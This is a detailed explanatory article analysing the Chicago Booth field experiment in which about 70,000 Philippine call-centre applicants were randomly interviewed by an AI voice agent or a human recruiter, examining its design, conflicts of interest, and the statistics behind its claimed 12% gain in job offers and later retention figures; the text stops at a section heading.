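# The Chicago Booth study of AI and human job interviews with 70,000 applicants

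## What was reported, and how the hiring process worked

In the spring of 2025, two economists, Brian Jabarian of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam, ran an experiment on job interviews in the Philippines. A computer randomly assigned nearly all of about 70,000 applications for call-centre jobs to one of three groups: an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent (software that holds a spoken conversation), or a choice between the two. Economists call this a natural field experiment because the randomisation took place within ordinary hiring, with real applicants and real jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reported that applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those in the human group, and more likely to start work and stay for a month.

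Human recruiters reviewed each interview, whether a person or the AI voice agent had conducted it, along with the applicant's test results, and decided whether to make an offer. Chicago Booth's own article on the study, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, has the summary line "A study of 70,000 job applicants evaluates machine screening." "Screening" here means interviewing, though most people would take it to mean deciding who goes forward. The article explains this further down, but ends by suggesting that machine screening could evolve into "AI selection", which the experiment did not test.

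The study's second limitation is its scope. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment systems, notes that the study covers only one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs, which restricts how widely the result applies.

Jabarian and Henkel registered the trial on 6 March 2025, the day before the first applications entered it, and the data cover applications through 7 June. Their analysis plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), describes the aim as studying the effects of "replacing human-to-human conversations with human-AI conversations" in job interviews. The first paper is dated 18 August 2025. Chicago Booth Review, the school's magazine, filed its article under March 2026 and still carried it in October. A new version of the paper appeared on the arXiv repository in July 2026 and was revised in September.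 On 13 November 2026, the magazine released a video about the study, *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, by which time the voice agent it described dated from the spring of the previous year.

The 12% figure is the same in the first and latest versions, but the framing has changed. In 2025, Jabarian and Henkel asked whether AI could match human recruiters. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) treats AI agents as "information-collection technologies" and puts more weight on how consistently they interview. It also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian's website lists a new post as assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University from September 2026.

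### The firm and the labour market

The recruiters worked for PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. It belongs to Teleperformance, an $11 billion outsourcing group that runs customer service for large corporations. During the experiment, PSG recruited for 48 job postings across 43 client accounts in industries such as technology, insurance, retail and healthcare. It handled the applications at 26 sites in 19 Philippine cities, with most of the work in Metro Manila and the Central Visayas.

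PSG had a voice agent called Anna but no data to show that it could interview as well as a person, according to WAMC's *Recruiting companies are starting to hold job interviews using AI* (2025). Jabarian told the programme that finding a willing firm had taken three to four years. On 1 August 2025, after the experiment and 17 days before the date on the first paper, he accepted an unpaid advisory position as PSG's Chief AI Economist, along with a renewed five-year research partnership. Jabarian and Henkel disclose this on the paper's first page and state that the firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. The firm stood to gain from a good result. The registration listed job offers, job starts and retention as outcomes before the results existed, which makes it harder to pick favourable outcomes afterwards.

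The jobs paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos a month, or about $280 to $435. Regional minimum wages in the Philippines ranged from $125 to $260 a month at the time, so even the lowest-paid jobs paid slightly more than the highest minimum. One sample advertisement is for a shift from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. and requires a high-school diploma and "average communication skills". Jabarian and Henkel list more demanding requirements, including fluent English and strong analytical thinking. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, the economist Seth Benzell doubted that "strong" was the right adjective.

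More than 1.5 million people work in the Philippine customer service industry, many of them answering calls from the United States. An estimated up to 60% of call-centre workers in the United States leave each year, and Jabarian and Henkel cite similar numbers for the Philippines, so recruitment never stops. Several recruitment firms compete for the same people, who often apply to more than one at once, and a firm that takes too long over a good applicant may lose them to a rival. PSG therefore kept the entry barrier low and interviewed as many people as it could, knowing that a substantial fraction would be unfit for the job.

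### From profile to onboarding

Hiring at PSG had eight steps: profile, screening, scheduling, interview, tests, review and decision, background check, and onboarding. The experiment varied who conducted the interview.

About three-quarters of the applications were remote, meaning that people expressed interest online and later had a telephone interview. The rest were walk-in applications, made in person at one of PSG's recruitment sites.

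The second step was light screening. PSG invited every eligible walk-in applicant to an interview. For remote applicants, an algorithm computed an "engagement score", which added points for a working telephone number and e-mail address, for opening the firm's messages and for replying "yes" to them, and deducted points for replying "no". Applicants who scored below a low threshold heard nothing further. This screening came before the random assignment, so it could not favour one kind of interviewer. Across both kinds of application, 3,828 of the 70,884 received (about one in twenty) never led to an interview invitation, so most of the selection was left to the interview.

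PSG then sent interview invitations by telephone, text message and e-mail. The written invitations were identical for the AI and human groups. A scheduling program assigned applicants to recruiters in rotation. Human interviewers need a free slot, whereas the voice agent can call at any hour. Benzell and Fradkin thought people tend to overlook this advantage when they ask whether AI can interview well.

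A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Remote applicants spoke to either kind of interviewer by telephone. Walk-in applicants met a human recruiter face to face, or took the voice agent's call at the recruitment site. Both kinds of interviewer worked from the same guide, which has 14 topics. In the November 2026 video, Chicago Booth Review describes all 14 as required, but in the 2025 paper 14 is the maximum, and only ten apply to everyone:

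- the introduction, and where the applicant saw the job
- motivation and the risk of leaving early
- education, pay expectations and possible start date
- contact details, and any past work for the firm
- the next steps, and a closing exchange with room for questions and referrals

The other four depend on the role and the applicant's work history. Applicants for on-site roles answer questions about their commute, and remote applicants say whether they have a computer and a reliable connection for the tests. People with work experience discuss their past jobs, and former employees go through a check on whether the company would rehire them. Some questions have a clear right answer, such as whether the applicant can travel to the site, while others are open-ended. Jabarian put the open-ended share at around 30% in Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025).

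Human recruiters could depart from the script as long as they asked the essential questions, for example to probe an employment gap or a string of short jobs. They also ran mock calls with applicants who had a background in financial accounts or technical support, such as a call with a customer whose payment had failed. The voice agent had instructions to follow the same structure, but role-play seems to have been a plan for later, since David Koch, PSG's chief transformation and innovation officer, spoke of simulated scenarios in Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* as something AI recruiters could do. At the start of each call, Anna told the applicant that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the recording and make the final decision.

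An interview could also end early if an applicant failed a fixed requirement such as location. Jabarian and Henkel's scheme for classifying transcripts does not limit this outcome to human interviewers, so the voice agent may have done a little of this mechanical screening.

Applicants who completed the interview had to take a standardised test of about 30 minutes before they could reach the hiring decision. The language part covers reading and writing in English, with tasks such as completing sentences and spotting errors, and places people on the six-level European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient). The analytical part gives a score from 0 to 100 for attention to detail, verbal reasoning and numerical ability. Neither part involves speaking, although these are largely telephone jobs. Recruiters could use the interview to judge how an applicant sounded in conversation.

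In the sixth step, a recruiter reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results. The recruiter judged the interview on the applicant's customer service experience, spoken English, risk of quitting soon, and whether their pay expectations fitted the range on offer. The recruiter then scored the interview from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) and wrote a short justification. Clear answers and a solid grasp of the role earned a 3, while disorganised answers and little interest earned a 1.

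Recruiters judged each applicant against a quality threshold rather than ranking applicants for a fixed number of places. Client companies kept asking for staff, so hiring one good applicant did not take a place from another. If applicants had been competing for ten vacancies, extra offers to the AI group would have come at the expense of the other groups, and the comparison would have exaggerated the gain to the firm. Under a threshold, more offers in one group can mean more offers in total. Applicants' chances were not fully independent, however, because PSG had general monthly hiring targets for each site. A suitable applicant also needed a matching vacancy, and if there was none, PSG kept the profile on file.

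The client company mostly handled the last two steps, which were background and medical checks and then training. A substantial fraction of people who accept an offer fail the checks, never turn up for training or miss part of it. PSG therefore measures the quality of its hiring by whether people start the job and whether they are still employed a month later.

### How the voice agent works

A voice agent combines three technologies: speech recognition, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) and speech synthesis. The same combination is used outside recruitment. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an agent with these three parts that VKL Research built to conduct telephone opinion surveys.

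In WAMC's report, Anna asked a reporter what advice would help someone new to a call centre. The reporter recommended empathy for what the caller might be going through, and Anna called this "a great approach". Speech recognition first breaks the sound of such an answer into phonetic units and works out the most likely sequence of words. From this text, the language model chooses a reply, either the next question in the guide or a follow-up. Speech synthesis then works out the reply's pronunciation, stress and pace and turns it into sound.

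An outside vendor supplied PSG's agent and adapted it for the work. The speech recognition was built for Filipino-accented English, and the language model was further trained on thousands of the company's interviews. The system gave the model the relevant job description again at every turn of the conversation, and separate controls blocked replies that strayed off topic or broke the rules. These controls guarded against hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. A false statement about pay or conditions during an interview could put the firm in legal trouble.

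Delay is a harder problem in speech than in writing. The three stages run one after another, so their delays add up, and people notice even short silences on the telephone. In an appendix, Jabarian and Henkel put the agent's average response time at 0.4 to 1.8 seconds and call this indistinguishable from human turn-taking. They also warn there that a delay of more than a second breaks the flow of conversation, so the upper part of the range fails their own standard.

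Noise and accents cause transcription errors at the first stage, and these affect the later stages. Suppose an applicant on a bad mobile line says "fifteen months" and the software transcribes it as "fifty". The language model receives only the text, so it may skip the question about short employment that a recruiter would have asked. A recruiter who plays the recording can correct the number afterwards, but won't have the applicant's answer to that question.

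Tone of voice is lost in a similar way, because a transcript records the words and little of their delivery. Newer systems that process speech in real time still have this problem. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four leading ones, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and found that they act on people's words but miss how they are spoken. If an applicant hesitates before agreeing to night shifts, PSG's recruiter can hear the hesitation on the recording. Anna, working from the text, would most likely have moved on to the next topic.

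## How applicants were assigned, and what the comparison isolates

Of the 70,884 applications, 67,056 passed the light screening. PSG then randomly assigned them to the three groups using a computer program that Jabarian and Henkel had helped develop.

| Group | Remote | Walk-in | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29,682 | 10,421 | 40,103 | 59.8% |
| Human | 10,079 | 3,478 | 13,557 | 20.2% |
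| Choice | 9,927 | 3,469 | 13,396 | 20.0% |
| All | 49,688 | 17,368 | 67,056 | 100% |

The 12% figure compares the AI group with the human group, so it is based on 53,660 applications, not all 70,000. The choice group shows which applicants prefer which interviewer. It also supplied data for a second paper, *Choice as Signal*, by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of Florida State University. That paper uses the AI and human groups as a baseline for hiring in which applicants can't choose their interviewer, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

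The 70,000 applications came from 64,556 people, about 8% of whom applied more than once. Jabarian and Henkel do not say whether returning applicants kept the same kind of interviewer. If the program randomly assigned them again, some would have practised with one kind of interviewer before meeting the other. The researchers account for repeat applications in their margins of error, and their estimates barely change when they control for repeat applications and several other factors.

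PSG also chose the size of the groups. The researchers expected only that each would receive more than 10% of applicants in a given month. PSG assigned 60% to the AI and 20% to each of the other groups, and kept these shares fixed throughout. If it had sent more people to the AI in weeks when clients urgently needed staff, the AI group would have looked better for that reason alone. However, the 20% share left the human group small. Splitting the same 53,660 applications evenly between the AI and human groups would have made the margin of error about 13% narrower.

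### Why random assignment matters

An applicant can't have the same first interview with both a person and a machine, so nobody can observe how that applicant would have done with the other interviewer. Random assignment addresses this by making the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. If PSG had instead given the AI to everyone who asked for an evening call, many of them might have had day jobs, and recruiters might have made them more offers because of their work experience rather than because of the AI.

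Jabarian made a similar case to Chicago Booth Review. He said that studies of AI's impact had mostly asked people whether they used it, and that surveys have limits. He added that PSG now uses random assignment when it introduces its own AI.

Balance checks, which compare the groups on facts recorded before the interview, can show whether the assignment program worked. In both the AI and human groups, 60% of applications came from women, 19% came from referrals, 59% came from digital advertisements, and 26% were walk-ins. The average engagement score was 37.1 in each group. Jabarian and Henkel ran 12 such comparisons of these two groups, some on all applications and some on only remote or walk-in applications. The smallest p-value was 0.13, so chance would produce a gap at least that large 13% of the time. Two of the 24 comparisons with the choice group had p-values below the usual 5% threshold,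 about as many as chance would produce.

The checks do not cover age, schooling or work experience, but with groups this large, random assignment is unlikely to leave big differences in any of them. The balance table contains 103 more applications than the 67,056 in the text. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to matter.

Applicants counted towards their assigned group whatever happened next. Someone assigned to the AI group still counted in it if they never answered the phone or hung up on hearing that Anna was an AI. Economists call this an intention-to-treat comparison. Dropping such people would have left the AI group with its more willing members and made it less comparable to the human group.

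The 12% describes applicants *assigned* to an AI agent, although Jabarian and Henkel apply it to "applicants interviewed by AI agents" in the abstract of the latest version. Many applicants in both groups may never have had an interview, since transcripts exist for only 34,109 applications, about half of those randomised.

Comparisons among people who got further in the process are less reliable, because the interviewer may have affected who got there. For example, among walk-in applicants who took the language test, the human group averaged 3.24 out of 6 and the AI group 3.15, a statistically significant gap. The test came after the interview, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group before taking it, or the interview may have affected how hard applicants tried on the test. Results limited to people who accepted an offer have the same weakness.

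### The plan and what happened

Based on past numbers, Jabarian and Henkel expected 27,000 applications, 5,400 completed interviews and 1,080 job offers. They warned that the sample might be much larger or smaller because it depended on demand from client companies. PSG received 2.6 times as many applications as expected and made 6,319 offers, nearly six times as many as expected. About 9% of applications led to offers, compared with 4% in the plan. The researchers do not explain the difference. Either PSG was hiring unusually freely that spring or the plan's figures were rough.

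The extra applications allowed the experiment to detect smaller effects. The researchers left blank the registry field for the smallest effect the trial could reliably find. By a standard calculation, using the plan's numbers and the shares PSG later set, the AI group's offer rate would have had to differ by about 22% for the experiment to detect the difference four times out of five. With the actual numbers, about 9% was enough. The experiment as planned could easily have missed an effect of 12%.

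The original plan describes a three-month experiment but gives the last day as 7 May, only two months after the start. The first public registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Henkel and Jabarian, 2025), gives an end date of 8 May. The researchers uploaded a corrected plan on 25 March, and the updated entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), gives 8 June. The May date was probably a mistake, since 27,000 applications would take three months at the expected 9,000 a month.

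The correction to the end date came 18 days into the experiment, before anyone who had applied during it could have worked for a month. A late change would be a serious problem because researchers who can choose when to stop can wait for a favourable result.

As planned, the researchers made the main comparison using tests of proportions for yes-or-no outcomes such as job offers, and t-tests, which compare averages, for numerical outcomes such as interview scores. They also promised to run the comparisons separately for telephone interviews and interviews at a recruitment site, but the 2025 paper reports the effects on offers, job starts and retention only for the two combined.

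The plan also left the researchers some choice. It lists nine key outcomes without ranking them, and it doesn't say how long a person must stay to count as retained. The one-month cut-off is PSG's own measure, but the researchers had not committed to it in the original plan. They had also already analysed pilot data on most of the outcomes, which they said was to check that the data were complete and usable.

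Jabarian and Henkel list other departures from their registered plan in an appendix. The plan did not include the recruiter survey, and it left out any analysis of test scores because they did not yet know whether PSG would share them. Of eight planned measures of the transcripts, they count six as carried out and two as replaced, and they report that the planned measures lead to similar conclusions. Some of the six only loosely match the plan. For instance, the plan lists "response length", but the paper uses the number of questions the applicant asked. The registration therefore supports the transcript findings less than it supports the findings on offers and job starts.

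### What came with an AI interviewer

The randomized comparison measures the effect of everything that came with an AI interviewer, including a different way of judging the interview and, for some applicants, a different way of conducting it. It therefore can't establish by itself Chicago Booth's claim that voice agents detect signals relevant to hiring better than humans do.

In the human group, the recruiter who held the interview also scored it and decided on the offer. In the AI group, a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant made that decision from the transcript and recording. The same rotation assigned recruiters in both groups, so lenient recruiters were no more likely than strict ones to receive AI interviews.

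The design can't separate the effect of better interviewing from the effect of having applicants judged by someone who didn't interview them. A recruiter who has just spent an awkward 15 minutes with an applicant may mark them down for it, while a colleague who reads the transcript later may see only adequate answers. To separate the two effects, PSG would have needed a fourth group, in which a second recruiter judged human interviews from the record alone.

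Recruiters also knew which interviews Anna had conducted. They were told to apply the same criteria to everyone, but they may not have done so. A recruiter might forgive a muddled answer because the software could have misheard the applicant, or might distrust the whole interview because an AI conducted it. The experiment measures any such reactions only as part of the total effect. Recruiters who handled walk-in applications also knew whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it, because they were the ones who offered the choice. For remote applications, recruiters could not tell.

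Hiding the interviewer's identity from recruiters would have been difficult. PSG could have removed the names from transcripts, but recruiters need to hear how an applicant speaks English, and a recording reveals who conducted the interview. Job starts and retention offer a partial check, because recruiters can be generous with offers but don't decide whether a new employee passes the client's checks, turns up for training or stays for a month.

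Jabarian and Henkel write that the environment was the same for both kinds of interviewer. For walk-in applicants, only the building was the same. They met human recruiters face to face but spoke to Anna, the AI interviewer, by telephone. This difference affects 13,899 of the 53,660 applications in the main comparison. The other 39,761 are remote, so they provide a cleaner test of AI against human interviewing. The separate results the researchers had planned would have shown whether the gain holds for remote applicants.

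The last difference is that the voice agent, Anna, is available around the clock. This could lead more applicants to complete an interview, and PSG would then make more offers even if Anna's interviews were no better than a recruiter's.

The obvious check is to compare the share of each group that completed an interview, which is the first outcome listed in the plan. The 2025 paper replaces this measure with a classification of the transcripts, which leaves out anyone who was never interviewed. Availability probably mattered little for walk-in applications, because recruiters logged an interview score for 88% of them, with no significant difference between the AI and human groups. It is still unclear whether availability mattered for remote applications, which make up about three-quarters of the sample. A future experiment could settle this by making some applicants wait as long for the AI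 as they would for a recruiter.

A firm deciding whether to use the software may not care what produced the gain, since it would get the voice agent, the separate review and the round-the-clock calls together. The cause matters more for explaining the result. If most of the gain came from having a second person judge the interview, a firm could get much of it without AI.

The experiment compares two groups at a company that was already using AI for most of its interviews. Only about a quarter of the randomised applications needed a human interviewer, so recruiters may have had more time for each one than they would at a company without the software. But they also had to review Anna's interviews, which would have taken some of that time.

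### Funding and interests

PSG supplied the data, ran the random assignment, set the share of applicants in each group and sent the surveys to applicants and recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel say it had no part in the analysis. PSG could have ended the study early, because the researchers planned to stop collecting data if the company withdrew access. The balance checks make it unlikely that PSG steered stronger applicants towards Anna, but they can't show whether it would have let the study finish if the results had been embarrassing.

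The study's funding came from the Google Cloud Research Program, two University of Chicago programmes (Booth's Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence and the Becker-Friedman Institute's programme in behavioural economics) and the Swiss National Foundation. Google Cloud also provided computing infrastructure and engineering support, and the researchers used Google's Gemini models to classify the transcripts. Google sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that AI agents work. Jabarian and Henkel thank Google staff for technical help and don't mention them having any role in the analysis.

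Both researchers declared that they had no financial or personal conflicts of interest during the study. The partnership and advisory post that Jabarian accepted afterwards give him access to PSG's data for further experiments. Chicago Booth describes the interview study as the first of many in a research programme he leads, so he has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. He also had an ordinary career stake in the result, since the 2025 version is labelled as his job market paper, the main paper an economist shows universities when applying for posts.

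Outside researchers could test how much any of this matters by repeating the analysis with the original data, but the registry entry, last updated in August 2025, lists no public data.

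## Effects on job offers, job starts and retention

In the August 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel give the main results as shares of all applicants in each group, including those who never had an interview. In the AI group, 9.73% got a job offer, 6.62% started a job and 5.42% still had it a month later. In the human group, the shares were 8.70%, 5.63% and 4.62%.

| Outcome | AI group (40,103) | Human group (13,557) | Extra people per 1,000 applicants | 95% interval | Relative gain |
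|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got an offer | 3,904 | 1,179 | 10.4 | 4.8 to 15.9 | 12% |
| Started the job | 2,653 | 763 | 9.9 | 5.3 to 14.5 | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 2,172 | 626 | 8.0 | 3.8 to 12.2 | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants assigned to the AI instead of a recruiter, about ten more got an offer, ten more started a job and eight more stayed at least a month. Most accounts of the study quote these as relative gains of 12%, 18% and 17%. In both groups, more than 900 in every 1,000 applicants got no offer.

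The relative gain is larger for retention than for offers, even though the number of extra people is smaller. In the human group, 87 in 1,000 applicants got an offer and 46 stayed a month. The AI group had ten more offers and eight more people who stayed a month per 1,000 applicants, and eight is a larger share of 46 than ten is of 87.

### How precise the 12% is

The offer rate was 3,904 ÷ 40,103 = 0.0973 in the AI group and 1,179 ÷ 13,557 = 0.0870 in the human group, a difference of 0.0104 before rounding. Both rates would come out slightly differently if PSG repeated the experiment with new applicants. The standard error measures this variation. For a difference between two shares, it is

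√(0.0973 × 0.9027 ÷ 40,103 + 0.0870 × 0.9130 ÷ 13,557) = 0.0028

The 95% interval for the effect on job offers, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 4.8 to 15.9 extra offers per 1,000 applicants, a relative increase of 5% to 19%. The ranges for job starts (9% to 27%) and one-month retention (8% to 28%) are wider because fewer people reached those stages.

All three intervals lie well away from zero, and Jabarian and Henkel report p-values below 0.001. The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction, mainly because the human group was small. The calculation also counts every application as a different person, so allowing for repeat applicants would widen the intervals slightly.

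The researchers checked the results with regressions that controlled for the applicant's gender, how they had heard about the job, their engagement score, and whether they had submitted more than one application from six months before the experiment onward. The regressions also controlled for the week of the application, the recruiter, the city and the job posting. The three effects barely changed, so it is unlikely that the AI group did better because it happened to get more lenient recruiters or easier vacancies. These controls can't separate the effect of the AI's interviewing from the effects of the other things that came with it.

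### Where the gain arises

Of every 1,000 applicants in the human group, 87 got an offer, 81 accepted it, 56 started and 46 lasted a month. In the AI group, 97 got an offer, 90 accepted, 66 started and 54 lasted a month. Dividing each number by the one before it shows where the groups differ:

| Step | AI group | Human group | AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got an offer | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1.119 |
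| People with an offer who accepted it | 92.3% | 93.6% | 0.986 |
| People who accepted and then started | 73.6% | 69.1% | 1.065 |
| People who started and lasted a month | 81.9% | 82.0% | 0.998 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 1.17, which is the 17% gain in one-month retention among all applicants. Most of the gain comes from the offer step, and the rest from the step between accepting an offer and starting work.

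Applicants in the AI group were slightly less likely to accept an offer, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.086). Jabarian and Henkel report an acceptance rate of 92.14% for the AI group, although their own counts imply 92.3%. If the AI interview put applicants off the employer, it did so for very few of those who received an offer.

The difference after acceptance is larger. In the human group, 25 of the 81 people who accepted never started, compared with 24 of 90 in the AI group. Jabarian and Henkel report that 73.14% of those who accepted in the AI group started work, against 68.75% in the human group, with a p-value of 0.004 for the difference. Their percentages are slightly lower than those in the table, apparently because 21 people started work without a recorded acceptance.

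Recruiters don't run the client's checks or the training, so their leniency can't explain why a larger share of the AI group got through this step. One possible explanation is that AI interviews better revealed whether a person could manage the commute and the night shifts. Another is that AI interviews led to offers for people with fewer offers from other firms, who were therefore more likely to turn up. The experiment doesn't show how much either explanation contributed, because the people who accepted offers in the two groups may have differed to begin with.

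The paper's later versions also compare remote and walk-in applicants. Benzell and Fradkin, whose podcast discusses one of these versions, report that the gain in offers was especially large among remote applicants. Walk-in applicants had much higher offer rates whether the AI or a human interviewed them. The gain among remote applicants could come from the AI's round-the-clock availability, since, as Fradkin pointed out, someone who is ready to be interviewed today may be less motivated a week later. It can't come from replacing a face-to-face meeting with a call.

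The choice group's results fit this pattern less well. Subtracting the other two groups from the paper's totals leaves 1,236 offers to the choice group's 13,396 applicants, or 9.2%, between the rates of the AI and human groups. Jabarian and Henkel matched 4,160 applications across the three groups to employee records. If those records include everyone who started work, at most 744 starters came from the choice group, or 5.6% of its applicants. That is about the same rate as in the human group, although 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. If an AI interview had the same effect on people who chose it as on people assigned to it, about 6.4% should have started. Offering the choice may have had its own effect, or the employee records may be incomplete.

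### Whether AI-interviewed workers stay longer

About 82% of the people who started work lasted a month, in both the AI-interview and human-interview groups. The AI group had more workers still working after a month because more had started. The results are often summarised as showing that workers hired after an AI interview stay longer, but the first-month retention rates don't support this.

Chicago Booth's article reports 6% higher retention in the AI group among candidates who "actually accepted an offer and started the job", but the 6% in the paper is for everyone who *accepted* an offer, including those who never started. Of those who accepted, 60.07% in the AI group had started and were still employed a month later, compared with 56.52% in the human group. The difference disappears when people who never started are excluded.

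Among workers who started the job, the 95% interval for the difference in first-month retention runs from 3.3 percentage points lower in the AI group to 2.9 points higher. The experiment therefore rules out a large change in either direction, but not a small one.

*Chatbot Interviewers Fill More Jobs*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly confuses the groups. It applies the 18% gain in starts to applicants who had received an offer. Among those applicants, 68.0% started in the AI group and 64.7% in the human group, a gain of 5%. The article also credits AI interviews with "fewer quick departures", but about 12 of every 1,000 applicants in the AI group started and left within a month, compared with 10 in the human group. The AI group had more departures because more people were hired and the retention rate was the same.

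A personal blog post, *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, states that AI-interviewed applicants stayed "18% longer", which would mean that a job that used to last 100 days now lasted 118. The experiment found that more people were in work at a fixed date, which doesn't show how long jobs lasted on average.

### Retention up to four months

One month is a short time, even in a business with high turnover, so *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes the finding as "short-horizon retention". Jabarian and Henkel's first paper is dated August 2025, when many of the people they had followed could not yet have worked for four months.

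Later versions of the study follow applicants for longer. In the November 2026 video, Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that the AI group's advantage lasted "up to four months". Benzell and Fradkin put the four-month gain at 18% of the human group's rate. Eightfold AI, which sells its own AI interviewer, gives a range of 16% to 18% for periods up to four months in its blog post *Hiring heroes*.

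According to Benzell, about 2% of applicants in the human group, or roughly 270 people, still had the job after 120 days. If the AI group's rate was 18% higher, about 950 of its applicants still had the job. These numbers are small, so the 95% interval for the relative gain is wide, from around 3% to 35%. The advantage at four months is probably real but could be slight.

About 18% more applicants started work in the AI group than in the human group, and about 18% more were still there after four months. In both groups, a little over a third of those who started stayed that long, so these figures don't show workers staying longer after an AI interview. In the human group, 46 of every 1,000 applicants completed a month of work, but more than half of them had left by the end of the fourth month, so one-month retention is a poor guide to who will still be there after four.

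### The productivity of the people hired

In the abstract of the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel also report "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". Jabarian said in the video that the two groups of employees didn't differ on "productivity metrics". Neither the abstract nor the video names the metrics or gives a margin of error. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, which describes a version from January 2026, calls the two groups' performance "statistically identical", but not finding a difference doesn't show that none exists.

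The group sizes give a rough idea of how large a productivity difference the researchers could have missed. If PSG's clients had supplied a comparable productivity score for everyone who started, 2,653 people in the AI group and 763 in the human group, the experiment would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much workers typically vary). In a call centre where workers average 50 calls a day with a standard deviation of 10, that is slightly more than one call a day. With scores for only a quarter of these workers, the smallest reliably detectable difference would have been about twice as large.

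That is precise enough to detect a general fall in the quality of new workers, but much less useful for judging the *extra* workers, who make up only about one in seven of the AI group's starters. If the other six were just like the human group's hires, the extra worker would have to be nearly 0.8 standard deviations less productive to lower the average by 0.12. In the same imaginary call centre, each extra worker would handle about eight fewer calls a day. A smaller shortfall, say of four calls, would probably have gone unnoticed.

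Benzell worried that an AI interviewer might fail to detect the occasional applicant who would abuse customers, or fail to recognise someone exceptionally good. These mistakes would be too rare to change the retention rate, but PSG could lose a client because of one abusive employee.

### Why people left

Jabarian and Henkel compared workers who quit with those whose employer ended the job. People mostly quit to take another job, return to school or university, or look after family. Employers mostly dismissed people for repeated absence or failing performance checks. In the 2025 paper, 58.83% of leavers in the AI group had quit, compared with 58.54% in the human group.

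Jabarian gave a different figure in the video, saying "Forty percent of people left voluntarily in both cases." He may have misspoken, because the share whose employer ended the job was about 41% in both groups in the 2025 paper. The longer follow-up in the later version could also have changed the proportions, but the share who quit would have had to fall a lot. The AI and human groups were alike in both accounts.

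Benzell took the similar dismissal rates as evidence that recruiters had not simply become more lenient. Fradkin replied that the experiment had little power to detect a difference in dismissals. The small samples support his point, since only 481 people in the AI group and 137 in the human group started and left within a month. If the comparison covers those people, the true difference in the share who quit could be about nine percentage points in either direction.

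Benzell also thought that AI-interviewed workers were a little less likely to quit. The 2025 paper does not support this. In both groups, the same share of starters left within a month, and the same share of leavers had quit.

### Better information or a lower bar

PSG made more offers in the AI group, and the people it hired seem to have been no worse. This may be because the AI interviews gave recruiters better information, so that they recognised suitable applicants they would otherwise have rejected. Alternatively, recruiters may have applied a lower standard to AI interviews, and the extra people they hired were still good enough.

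Because PSG rejected most applicants, better information about them would lead to more offers, even though it should also expose unsuitable people. Suppose a recruiter makes an offer only when an applicant seems at least 60% likely to work out. After patchy interviews, 100 applicants each seem to have a 50% chance, so none of them gets an offer. Better interviews reveal that half of them have a 70% chance and half a 30% chance. The recruiter now makes 50 offers, and about 35 of those people work out. If the recruiter had kept the patchy interviews and lowered the bar to 50%, all 100 would have received offers and only about 50 would have worked out.

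If recruiters had become careless and let in weaker applicants from the AI group, a smaller share of that group's offers should have led to a lasting hire. The share was instead higher, with 55.6% of offers producing a worker who lasted a month, compared with 53.1% in the human group. The gap could be chance, and Fradkin described the gain in retention as "about proportional" to the gain in offers.

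The gain in job starts makes it less likely that recruiters simply lowered their standards after AI interviews. If they had made offers to everyone who would have got one after a human interview, plus ten borderline applicants per 1,000, nearly all ten extra offers would have had to lead to starts. Ordinarily about 65% of offers did, and borderline applicants are unlikely to be that much more reliable. Either the AI interviews changed which applicants got offers as well as how many, or chance has exaggerated the gain in starts.

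Turning up and staying are imperfect measures of ability. A strong applicant may have offers from several call centres and leave for a better one, while a weaker applicant stays because nobody else is hiring them, so lowering the hiring standard could raise retention. Benzell thought the main risk in this market was hiring people who were too good and soon left. Fradkin doubted this and compared those who left to Uber drivers who stop because they only needed money for a few weeks. The paper lists taking another job among the main reasons for quitting, which gives Benzell's concern some basis but doesn't show that the people who left were more able.

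Jabarian favours the better-information explanation. He told Chicago Booth that the pattern was "more consistent with improved signal extraction". The people hired went on to do well with customers, he argued, so they were not just applicants with weak social skills who had been helped through the interview. This argument depends on the productivity results, in which a modest weakness among the extra workers could easily have gone undetected.

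Recruiters' decisions are some evidence against his view, because they relied less on the interview score and more on the written language test when the AI had conducted the interview. As Benzell remarked, one would expect recruiters to give an interview more weight if it had become more informative. They may not have realised that it had, or they may have trusted the AI's interviews less than their own.

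The AI's availability may also have led to more offers by increasing the number of completed interviews. This would fit the large gain among remote applicants, but it wouldn't explain why people who accepted an offer were more likely to start.

Better information from AI interviews seems a more likely explanation than recruiter leniency alone, though both may have contributed. PSG could test this by having recruiters make offers to the same share of applicants who complete interviews in each group. If AI interviews were more informative, a larger share of the AI group's offers should still lead to productive workers who stay, but this advantage should disappear if recruiters had only been more lenient.

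## What the interview transcripts show

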